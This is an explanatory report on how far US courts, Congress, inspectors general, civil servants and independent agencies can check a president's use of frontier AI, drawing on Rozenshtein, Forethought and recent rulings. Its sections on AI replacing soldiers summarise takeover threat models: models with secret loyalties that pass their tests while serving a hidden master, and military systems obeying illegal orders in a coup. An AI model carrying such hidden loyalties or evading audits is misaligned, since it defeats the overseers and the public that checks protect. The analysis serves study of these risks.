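# US institutional checks on presidential use of advanced AI: how strong they are and where they have weakened

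## How a president could direct advanced AI, and what a check has to do

In American government, a check is a person or institution that can stop, delay, expose or reverse an action of the executive, which means the president and the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Courts and Congress are the familiar checks, but state governments, newspapers, career officials who won't sign an order and companies that won't sell to the government can also act as checks. Presidents have also faced an unwritten limit, because governing takes an enormous number of people, who are slow and sometimes stubborn. Frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, weakens that limit. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video that lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

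### Who builds and holds frontier AI

A few private companies develop the most advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). All five are American or have American parent companies. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By its middle estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, which used the least of the five, about 600,000.

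The companies that build AI models often don't own the computers they run on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that industry's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. About three quarters of that capacity is in the United States.

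The US government buys and regulates frontier AI, but does not own it in the way it owned the atomic bomb. Rozenshtein reports that federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold within a year. The government restricts the sale of the best chips to China, and a June 2026 executive order gives parts of the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

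The president may also be able to direct frontier AI, in two ways. First, the armed forces answer to the president and already use the models. Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting during the fighting with Iran. Second, the president may have legal power to give orders to the AI companies.

### Four routes from the White House to the model

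A president who wants a company's model for some purpose can go about it in four ways.

1. Buying. The government pays and negotiates the terms of use: in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $800 million in AI contracts, by Rozenshtein's account.
2. Persuading. The president asks and the companies agree without a legal duty to: in September 2026 six of them signed a safety accord that President Trump called "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
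3. Compelling. The president uses a statute to order a company to supply: in February 2026 officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on national defence needs, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).
4. Punishing. The government makes refusal expensive: days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, as the legal publication Lawfare reported.

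Compulsion is the least explored of these. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in the Act. One lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's, and agencies use it routinely. Under the other, much broader power, the president can require a firm to accept a contract and can allocate goods and services on conditions the president chooses. Rozenshtein thought it an open question whether this second power would cover an AI model without its maker's restrictions on use, but thought the broad wording somewhat favored the government.

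That uncertainty helps whoever is threatening to use the Act. A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties, so the Act can change its behaviour even if no one invokes it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage."

Presidents have been widening their use of the Defense Production Act for decades. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a wartime measure that administrations of both parties have turned into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. As of February, the Act's most recent extension ran through September 2026. Spending under the Act continued after that, with up to $150 million for oil refineries announced on 8 October in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department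 to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), but a funding programme doesn't prove that the power to compel is still in force.

The four routes leave different traces for anyone trying to check them. A purchase produces a contract and a line in a budget. A compulsory order gives the company something to challenge in court. A phone call from the White House may leave no written record, and a company that gives in to it has little reason to disclose it.

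A president can also bypass AI companies by using models they have released for anyone to run. In early 2025 DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. As Rozenshtein points out, Meta could not refuse because it had already published the model. Llama 2 was well behind the most advanced models by then, but it was adequate for sorting email.

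### What a check has to do

The Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress passes laws, approves government spending, can investigate, and can impeach and remove a president. The president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and can veto bills, which Congress can then pass only with two thirds of both houses. Federal courts decide whether laws and executive acts are valid, but only when someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, brings a case. Congress has also created inspectors general and independent agencies within the executive branch. The Supreme Court sharply reduced those agencies' independence from the president in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026. The states have their own legislatures, police, prosecutors and courts. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president generally cannot give governors orders.

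Whether any of these checks can restrain a president in a particular case depends on five things: whether it can detect the conduct, who can invoke it, what it can do, whether the executive will obey it, and whether it is fast enough.

A simple example from public spending, with no AI involved, shows what a check has to do. In September 2026 the president signed a stopgap law that funds agencies at the previous year's levels through 11 December and blocks new defence production (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Suppose the Department of War (the Pentagon's name since September 2025) uses that money to start building a new armoured vehicle. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation from Congress, so the department is breaking the law.

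A vehicle purchase is fairly easy to detect because it leaves a contract, payments and eventually the vehicles themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can ask for the paperwork, and so can the department's inspector general. A secret vehicle would be harder to detect. A new use of an AI model could be harder still, because a department can repurpose software it already has without signing a contract or building anything. The supplier may not be able to help either, since Forethought notes that contracts often require the AI company to retain none of the data.

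Several people can start a check. A contracting officer can refuse to sign a contract, and an inspector general can open an inquiry without being asked. A committee chair can call a hearing, though chairs come from the majority party and may not want to embarrass a president from their own party. Courts have to wait for someone to sue. A taxpayer who dislikes the spending normally lacks standing, though a rival manufacturer might have it. Someone whose records an AI system has secretly searched could have a real injury and never find out.

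These officials and institutions have different powers. The contracting officer's refusal delays the purchase until a superior finds someone willing to approve it. GAO can publish a finding that the spending was illegal, but the finding doesn't recover the money. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which halts the work while the case is pending. Congress can cut the department's next budget.

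Even when a check is used, the executive may not comply. A GAO opinion does not bind the department it concerns. An injunction does, but judges rely on marshals to enforce it, and the marshals belong to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. The executive complies mainly because its own officials think they must and because open defiance would lose it support.

In this example, an audit or a lawsuit can easily take too long, because the ban on new production lasts only until 11 December. Something similar happened in 2019, when President Trump moved Pentagon money to a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the wall funding he asked for. A trial judge blocked the work, but in July the Supreme Court let it go ahead while the case continued. By the time an appeals court ruled the transfer unlawful, in June 2020, contractors had been building for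 most of a year.

AI can cut the time the executive needs to act from months to minutes. Rozenshtein imagines a military system that detects a foreign intrusion, chooses a counterattack and completes it in about three minutes. In his scenario, the president hears of it over breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it later that day from CNN.

A check that fails on one question can still help a check that fails on another. An inspector general with full access but no power to stop anything may supply the evidence that a court needs. But if nobody outside the executive can see a given use of AI, their power to stop it makes little difference.

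### Three kinds of misuse

The relevant check depends on what has gone wrong. In another of Rozenshtein's examples, an AI system identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts enforcement against all of them. Congress wrote the law, the president has a duty to carry it out, and treating identical violations the same way may well be fairer than leaving them to the discretion of overworked officials. Rozenshtein worries that Congress set harsh penalties assuming that most small cases would not be pursued. If he is right, this use of AI is lawful but unwise, and a court can do little about it. The remedy is a new statute or an election, though many voters may not want one.

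People who favour strong presidential control would go further and argue that AI could make government more answerable to voters by carrying the president's priorities through a workforce of nearly 3 million. The president and vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation, a point the Supreme Court has relied on. On this view, some of the friction that critics want to protect is just unelected officials getting their way. Rozenshtein sets out this argument but rejects it, because he sees that friction as part of what protects Americans from tyranny. The disagreement is mainly about conduct that breaks no law.

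Unlawful use breaks an existing rule, as when a president orders troops to fire on a peaceful crowd. Courts can act in such cases, and soldiers have a duty to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to resist. He also shows that the line between lawful and unlawful use has become less clear, since an AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, an ability that current civil liberties law did not anticipate.

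Entrenchment is the use of power to make a leader hard to remove. The extreme form is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that need. The paper acknowledges that this would require AI much more capable than anything available at the time, deployed inside armies and governments. Slower forms of entrenchment, such as surveilling opponents or producing more propaganda than any rival can match, require less, and each step may be lawful. Entrenchment also makes other abuses harder to correct, because the next Congress can repeal a bad policy, and a court can stop a crime, only while both institutions still work.

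### Why the answer matters

Much of the case for keeping frontier AI in a few American hands assumes that these checks work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead, and that the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months over China. One of its reasons is that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, whom AI may make unnecessary. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to read the paper carefully but not to dismiss it. An American government could use AI to replace its enforcers too, and the paper's argument would then hold only if something else restrained that government.

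Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the state to absorb the leading AI labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. The prospect did not much trouble him because, as he wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* (quoted by Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*), "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". Their record is mixed. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, but in 1944 it had upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Throughout those 200 years, the government also depended on people who could refuse to carry out orders.

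Some who share the strategic worry about China doubt that existing checks are adequate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which treats the race with China as already under way, warns: "Traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this." Amodei calls existing legal and constitutional protections "not fully equipped" for the threat. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in an earlier essay that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Somebody has to be able to enforce that exception against a president who disagrees. Forethought considers an AI-enabled coup significantly more likely if a single project develops frontier AI alone, and advises governments to avoid centralising development unless other dangers make it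 necessary. It also believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them started at once.

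## Officials and soldiers who can refuse, and what changes when AI does their work

A president can sign an order alone but needs other people to carry it out. Officials and soldiers draft the regulations, release the money, fly the aircraft and make the arrests, and any of them can refuse, stall, ask for the order in writing or call a reporter. Most never do, but a president planning something illegal has to guess in advance who might, and that uncertainty is sometimes enough to stop the plan.

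Officials can fail to carry out lawful orders too. Rozenshtein quotes President Truman's prediction of how Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would fare as president: "he'll say, 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, thinks civil servants have freedom mostly because no one can supervise millions of people, and much less because of any formal authority.

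### How refusal worked in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. The army then banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, so martial law could last only if its members could not vote. Police closed the gates, and soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to enter the building. Even so, 190 of the 300 members got inside, some by climbing the fence, and about two and a half hours after the declaration all 190 voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

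Several officers later said they had held back. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak said he had thought the order illegal and had not carried it out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told a unit on its way to the Assembly to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said martial law had ended quickly partly because of protesters and partly because soldiers and police had done their jobs half-heartedly.

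The refusals were partial and came late. Kwak had already sent troops to the Assembly, and the officers gave their accounts after martial law had failed, when they had good reason to stress their reluctance. Still, it was enough that some of them went slowly while the Assembly gathered a majority, which they could do because each order had to pass through a person on its way to the building.

### AI as the president's proxy

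Rozenshtein lists five ways AI could add to a president's power, four of which widen what the president can do. The threat of AI-enabled attacks could keep emergency powers in force permanently, automated enforcement could catch every violation of every rule, and AI propaganda could overwhelm public debate. National security systems could operate inside what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", a model that nobody can fully explain, surrounded by official secrecy.

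The fifth mechanism concerns the president's control over the government. It builds on the unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Lawyers debating this theory have mostly argued about whom the president may fire, including members of independent commissions. Rozenshtein thinks practical limits on the president's control have mattered more. He estimates that even a detail-oriented president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues. Officials handle everything else, and they may not know or care what the president wants.

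AI could close that gap in stages. The first stage, monitoring, has begun. After its mass email, DOGE asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Similar software could search emails, memos and chat messages for signs of dissent, and federal employees have little legal privacy at work. Next, the White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict the president's view on subjects the president had never considered. Rozenshtein calls this imagined model "TrumpGPT". Officials would run every memo and recommendation through it to compare, for example, new guidance on organic food labels with the president's farm priorities. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of the results and correct the model's errors.

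Only the monitoring has a documented example, and the rest is Rozenshtein's projection. But the scheme needs no technical breakthrough and would not require replacing any officials. Officials who disagreed with the model could still object, but only on the record, where a superior could see it, and quiet delay would become much harder. Supporters of presidential control should also worry that officials would be obeying a guess about the president's wishes, and that whoever trained the model would heavily influence that guess.

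### AI in place of soldiers and officials

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI replaced officials and soldiers altogether. They count more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter would therefore have to win over many people at once.

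An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle, and Davidson and colleagues argue that a country could end up with one without anyone planning a coup. Armed forces automate because their rivals are doing it. The head of state asks that the new systems obey presidential orders, which sounds reasonable because the head of state is already the lawful commander. In one of their scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order when the two conflict. A war or a natural disaster would make such mistakes more likely, because governments would deploy systems faster and with less scrutiny. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

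Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system passes its tests but serves someone other than its apparent master. They think the head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this. The executive could replace engineers with obedient AI, order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and have each model pass that loyalty to its successor until one runs military equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025, building such a loyalty into a leading model unnoticed would have been very difficult, but Davidson and colleagues expect advances in AI to make it much easier, especially once AI does the research that engineers do now. Detection should improve too, though auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking. Secret loyalties threaten a president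 as much as anyone. In the most detailed scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, the director of a national AI project uses secretly loyal robots to surround the White House.

Exclusive access to advanced AI is a danger even if the army never automates. Suppose only a president and a few officials could use AI that was far better than any human at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could use it to find gaps in constitutional safeguards, plan a propaganda campaign, or design weapons to be built in automated factories, where there would be no workers to report them. If the army did have automated weapons, the group could try to hack them, or ask the AI whether the weapons would follow the group's orders in a coup. Everyone else might not know that AI this capable existed.

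In April 2025, AI models fell far short of what these scenarios require. They have improved a great deal since then, so the arguments about loyalty now depend more on whether governments give AI the jobs of soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how likely their scenarios are, and some of the scenarios require legislators, judges and generals to give way rather easily. They are most convincing when they make the modest point that a president could acquire an obedient AI workforce for ordinary reasons, such as speed or cost, and discover only later what else it made possible.

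### What has happened to the people who can refuse

The US army still relies on human soldiers, but since January 2025 the administration has made it easier to remove several kinds of officials who might object to an order or report it.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments and report to Congress, were the first target. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, the dismissals removed the inspectors general of all but two cabinet agencies. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and specific reasons that the law required. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch, whose office at the Defense Department would have been well placed to examine a secret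 military use of AI.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law by firing the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She found no irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement, partly because Trump could give notice, wait 30 days and remove them again. The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that Trump had nominated successors to four of the eight by May 2025, and that the two sides were still preparing to argue about the remaining claims in July 2026. The statute guaranteed Congress a month's warning, not that an inspector general would keep the job, and no court can supply that warning afterwards.

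In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Commanders rely on military lawyers to tell them whether a strike or a domestic deployment is lawful. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. An administration is entitled to choose its senior legal advisers, and the replacements may give the same advice as their predecessors. But junior lawyers know that the top lawyers were replaced, and that may make them less willing to tell a general "no".

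The widest legal change affects senior civil servants. Agencies generally need a good reason to fire a career employee, who can then appeal. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 employees into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which removes that right to appeal and lets agencies fire them more or less at will. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 affected positions in 54 major agencies. The share of staff affected varies widely by agency. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending for the White House, moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture moved 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000.

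Bednar found that many of the positions involve managing procurement, personnel and budgets rather than making policy. That matters for AI because a department buying a system for a dubious purpose needs its procurement managers to cooperate. The list also includes lawyers, and epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The total is far below the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) earlier estimate of 50,000 positions, about 2% of the federal workforce. Bednar suspects that the administration started with a list it could defend in court and will add to it later. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*, reports that a senior official said no more transfers were being prepared, although the president could order them. Several unions and advocacy groups are suing over the new category.

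Whistleblowers in these jobs have also lost an outside channel. Their complaints used to go to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. Under the new rules they go to the general counsel of the employee's own agency, according to Defense One (2026). OPM (2026) has given agencies a model policy against retaliation, and its director, Scott Kupor, denies that the new category interferes with whistleblower protections. The protections still exist formally, but an employee who wants to report an illegal use of AI would now depend on the department's own top lawyer to take the complaint seriously.

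The administration has also fired some employees without relying on civil service law, arguing that Congress cannot restrict such dismissals because Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president. Trial judges have disagreed. Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October 2026 that firings of this kind violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In another ruling, which Lawfare describes, Judge Nachmanoff gave "a clear 'no'" to the question of whether limits on removing a lower-ranking officer stop the president from doing the job. Higher courts may disagree. The full bench of a federal appeals court took up the question in June, a step such courts reserve for their most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

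The federal workforce has also shrunk. Kupor put departures during 2025 at about 317,000, against some 68,000 new hires. Many of those who left retired or resigned, but in February 2025 agencies also fired about 25,000 probationary employees, most of them recently hired. A judge later found that OPM had unlawfully directed those firings and had falsely given agencies poor performance as the reason. Heckman's *Court finds OPM unlawfully directed mass firings* reports that the ruling corrected the employees' records but didn't give them their jobs back. A smaller civil service has fewer people to notice misconduct and more reason to hand work to AI, though it isn't automatically more obedient.

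Courts have been more effective against a rule for future employees. OPM had asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. In September 2026 a judge blocked the question for federal jobs nationwide because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union and one of the plaintiffs.

### Should officials be able to slow a president down?

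The administration has a serious case for these changes. Voters elect the president, but not the deputy director who quietly lets the president's programme die. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the June 2026 order, cites figures showing that barely two fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Kupor told reporters that employees may hold any political views so long as they carry out "lawful orders and policy directives". The same powers would also pass to a future Democratic president.

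Some of this is hard to dispute. A civil servant who obstructs a lawful policy out of personal dislike isn't protecting the Constitution, and a government whose managers can't remove bad employees serves the public poorly. Rozenshtein wants to preserve bureaucratic friction, but he also thinks AI could make public services faster and less biased.

The same job protection covers officials who obstruct a lawful policy and officials who refuse to break the law. Federal law forbids agencies to punish most employees for refusing an order that would require them to act illegally, but for staff in Schedule Policy/Career, the agency that gave the order also enforces that ban. Much therefore depends on what counts as "lawful", Kupor's word, and an employee who disputes it has lost access to most of the outside bodies that could settle the question before the dismissal takes effect. Easier removal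 for proven misconduct, with a quick appeal to someone outside the agency, would have met much of the administration's complaint while doing less to weaken protection for employees who refuse illegal orders.

AI could make government easier to check in one respect, because it can leave a written record. When an official quietly delays a task or a superior drops a hint in conversation, there may be no trace. A model's instructions exist as text, and a department can log every request and answer, so an investigator could later see what it told the system to do. Forethought recommends that AI developers keep and review such logs, because a series of requests can reveal a plot even when each request looks innocent on its own. But someone outside the chain of command has to be able to read the logs, and the executive can classify them or choose not to keep them. Someone also has to ask for the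 logs, whereas a troubled employee can go to a congressional office uninvited.

Present AI systems still need staff who can refuse, but even partial automation can reduce the number of people who have to agree to something most of their colleagues would reject. In Project Maven, 20 people with AI do work that once took 2,000. Suppose that nine out of ten analysts would refuse to help spy on the president's opponents. In a workforce of 2,000, that leaves 200 willing analysts, a tenth of the number the job requires without AI. With AI, the job requires only 20, so the government has ten willing people for every post. Each of the 20 could disrupt the work more by refusing than one analyst in 2,000 could, but the president's appointees would get to choose them.

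### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over work from people who can refuse illegal orders, developers could train it to refuse them too. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors call this law-following AI. Forethought also recommends that AI systems obey the law and decline to help anyone break it, and that government contracts and the rules companies publish for their models' behaviour require this. A security robot trained this way would not help drag legislators out of a parliament, whoever gave the order. Nobody could pressure it, as they could a human guard, by threatening its pension.

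When people disagree about what the law is, there are drawbacks both to training a model to accept the president's interpretation and to training it to reach its own. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on employees throughout the executive branch. A model trained to accept those interpretations would not refuse anything the president's lawyers had approved. If a model were instead trained to reach its own view, it might overrule an elected president on a question on which judges disagree, and the company that trained it would have shaped that view.

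Davidson and colleagues raise further problems. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each insist the other is acting illegally. A model may lack the facts to tell a lawful arrest from an unlawful one, and a leader with good AI advice could write a legal justification designed to persuade it. Some dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into a model, may not be crimes. Armed forces may also resist using models that judge legality themselves, because current military systems follow instructions and their human operators decide what is lawful. Rozenshtein adds that researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

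As a rough compromise, military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful but requires them to refuse one that is obviously criminal. AI could follow the same rule, which would require it to refuse to take part in massacres or attacks on a legislature. The rule would do little to stop a president from using AI to compile files on critics from information the government may legally buy. Variation in human judgment is also useful, because one officer may refuse an order that another would follow. A thousand copies of the same model will probably all make the same mistake.

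For that reason, Forethought suggests safeguards beyond the model's own judgment. Orders to military AI could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them, and armed forces could build their systems with AI from more than one developer. These measures would slow operations somewhat, which commanders will be reluctant to accept in a war. They would also restore to the chain of command a few people whose consent the president needs, but those people would be little check if the president could dismiss them as soon as they refused.

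## Independent agencies after the end of Humphrey's Executor

Congress has long tried to limit the president's power to fire certain officials. It did this mainly by creating independent agencies, federal bodies that are usually led by a multi-member board and that Congress meant to keep at some distance from the White House. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was the model for many of them. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The law let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause removal protection. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

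Presidents always had a good deal of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, filled seats as terms ended and could pressure it through the budget, and its priorities shifted with each new administration. Removal protection had a narrower effect, which was to let commissioners keep their jobs if they refused a White House request to open a case against a critic. Members of the minority party could rarely win a vote, but they saw the agency's files and could publish their objections. A few agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), worked this way by custom, with no explicit protection in their statutes.

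### From a postmaster to the FTC

The Constitution sets out how officials are appointed but, apart from impeachment, not how they are removed. The Supreme Court addressed this gap in Myers v. United States in 1926. President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out.

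Nine years later, the Court ruled the other way in Humphrey's Executor. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning it filled in the details of statutes for Congress and helped courts with their cases. By that reasoning, Humphrey had never exercised the president's power, so the president had no right to control him. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on the same model.

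In Morrison v. Olson (1988), the Court ruled seven to one that Congress could extend protection from removal to an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, because the president kept enough control over the office. But the Court also conceded that the FTC's powers were executive "at least to some degree", even in 1935. That undermined the 1935 decision, which had relied on the view that those powers were not executive.

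From 2010, the Court refused to extend removal protections to new kinds of officials. In Free Enterprise Fund (2010), it rejected a double layer of protection for members of an accounting board. The SEC alone could remove them, and only for cause, while its own members were also protected. In Seila Law (2020), the Court rejected protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in that case that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a multi-member agency, but his opinion for the Court in Slaughter (2026) ruled out that solution.

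### The removals of 2025

President Trump began dismissing commissioners soon after he took office. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that he dismissed dozens from agencies with for-cause protection. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) was among the first dismissed officials to win in court. A trial judge reinstated her under Humphrey's Executor, and the full D.C. Circuit appeals court let the ruling stand while the government appealed. In May 2025, in Trump v. Wilcox, the Supreme Court granted the government a stay, which suspended the ruling during the appeal. The stay also covered Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. The Court reasoned that letting a properly dismissed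 officer keep using executive power would do more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed officer out of her job.

In March 2025 Trump also fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the trial court, and in September the D.C. Circuit again refused a stay because the Supreme Court had decided the same question about the same agency 90 years earlier. The Supreme Court then granted a stay and took up the case. Slaughter was out of office for most of the 15 months between her dismissal and the final ruling, although the precedent in force throughout favored her.

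Some of these dismissals stopped agencies from working. The law firm Proskauer's *Removable At Will* (2025) explains that the NLRB could not decide appeals in unfair labour practice cases without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. The board regained a quorum in December 2025. That month, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the protections against removal for members of the NLRB and the Merit Systems Protection Board were unconstitutional. A federal employee fired for refusing an illegal order may therefore have to appeal to a board whose members the president can also fire.

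### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The six justices in the majority began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. Roberts followed Taft in arguing that officials whom the president cannot remove are not really the president's subordinates. He relied on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress created departments on the understanding that the president could already dismiss their heads. The modern FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. The Court held that each of these is an exercise of executive power. Roberts wrote of the 1935 decision, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

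Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, disputed the history. She noted that the Constitution doesn't mention a removal power, and that in 1790 Congress put the chief justice and the vice president on a commission that managed the national debt, though the president couldn't fire either from his main job. Roberts answered that the president could still have taken them off the commission. Neither opinion cites an example of a president doing so, so both sides are inferring a good deal from an untested arrangement.

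The reasoning covers most agencies that regulate private conduct, but the Court formally decided only the FTC's case. It left open whether judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court can be protected from removal, and it did not define the outer limits of executive power or address lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and found it notable that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. The administration's argument that Article II lets it fire career staff is therefore stronger now, though the justices have not accepted it.

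Trump soon applied the ruling's logic to another agency. By 10 July, four months before the midterm elections, he had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, which oversees the certification of voting systems. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported doubts about whether the commission could still approve important policies.

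### Accountability to whom?

The majority's best argument is that when the president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame for its decisions. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If five independent commissioners ban a popular AI product, or ignore one that injures children, voters cannot dismiss them, and the president can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, Caruso (2026) complains that FTC commissioners could make policy, prosecute and judge "with no meaningful check on their power".

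Supporters of the ruling also doubt that independence ever produced neutral expertise. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated. Roberts argued that agencies free of the president tend to become more obedient to Congress, and he could cite a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in support. He also argued that if Congress may shield the FTC because impartiality matters there, it could shield most of the Justice Department for the same reason, and an elected president might end up in charge of very little. He noted that the president "is not all powerful" even after Slaughter, citing the Court's 1952 ruling against the seizure of the steel mills.

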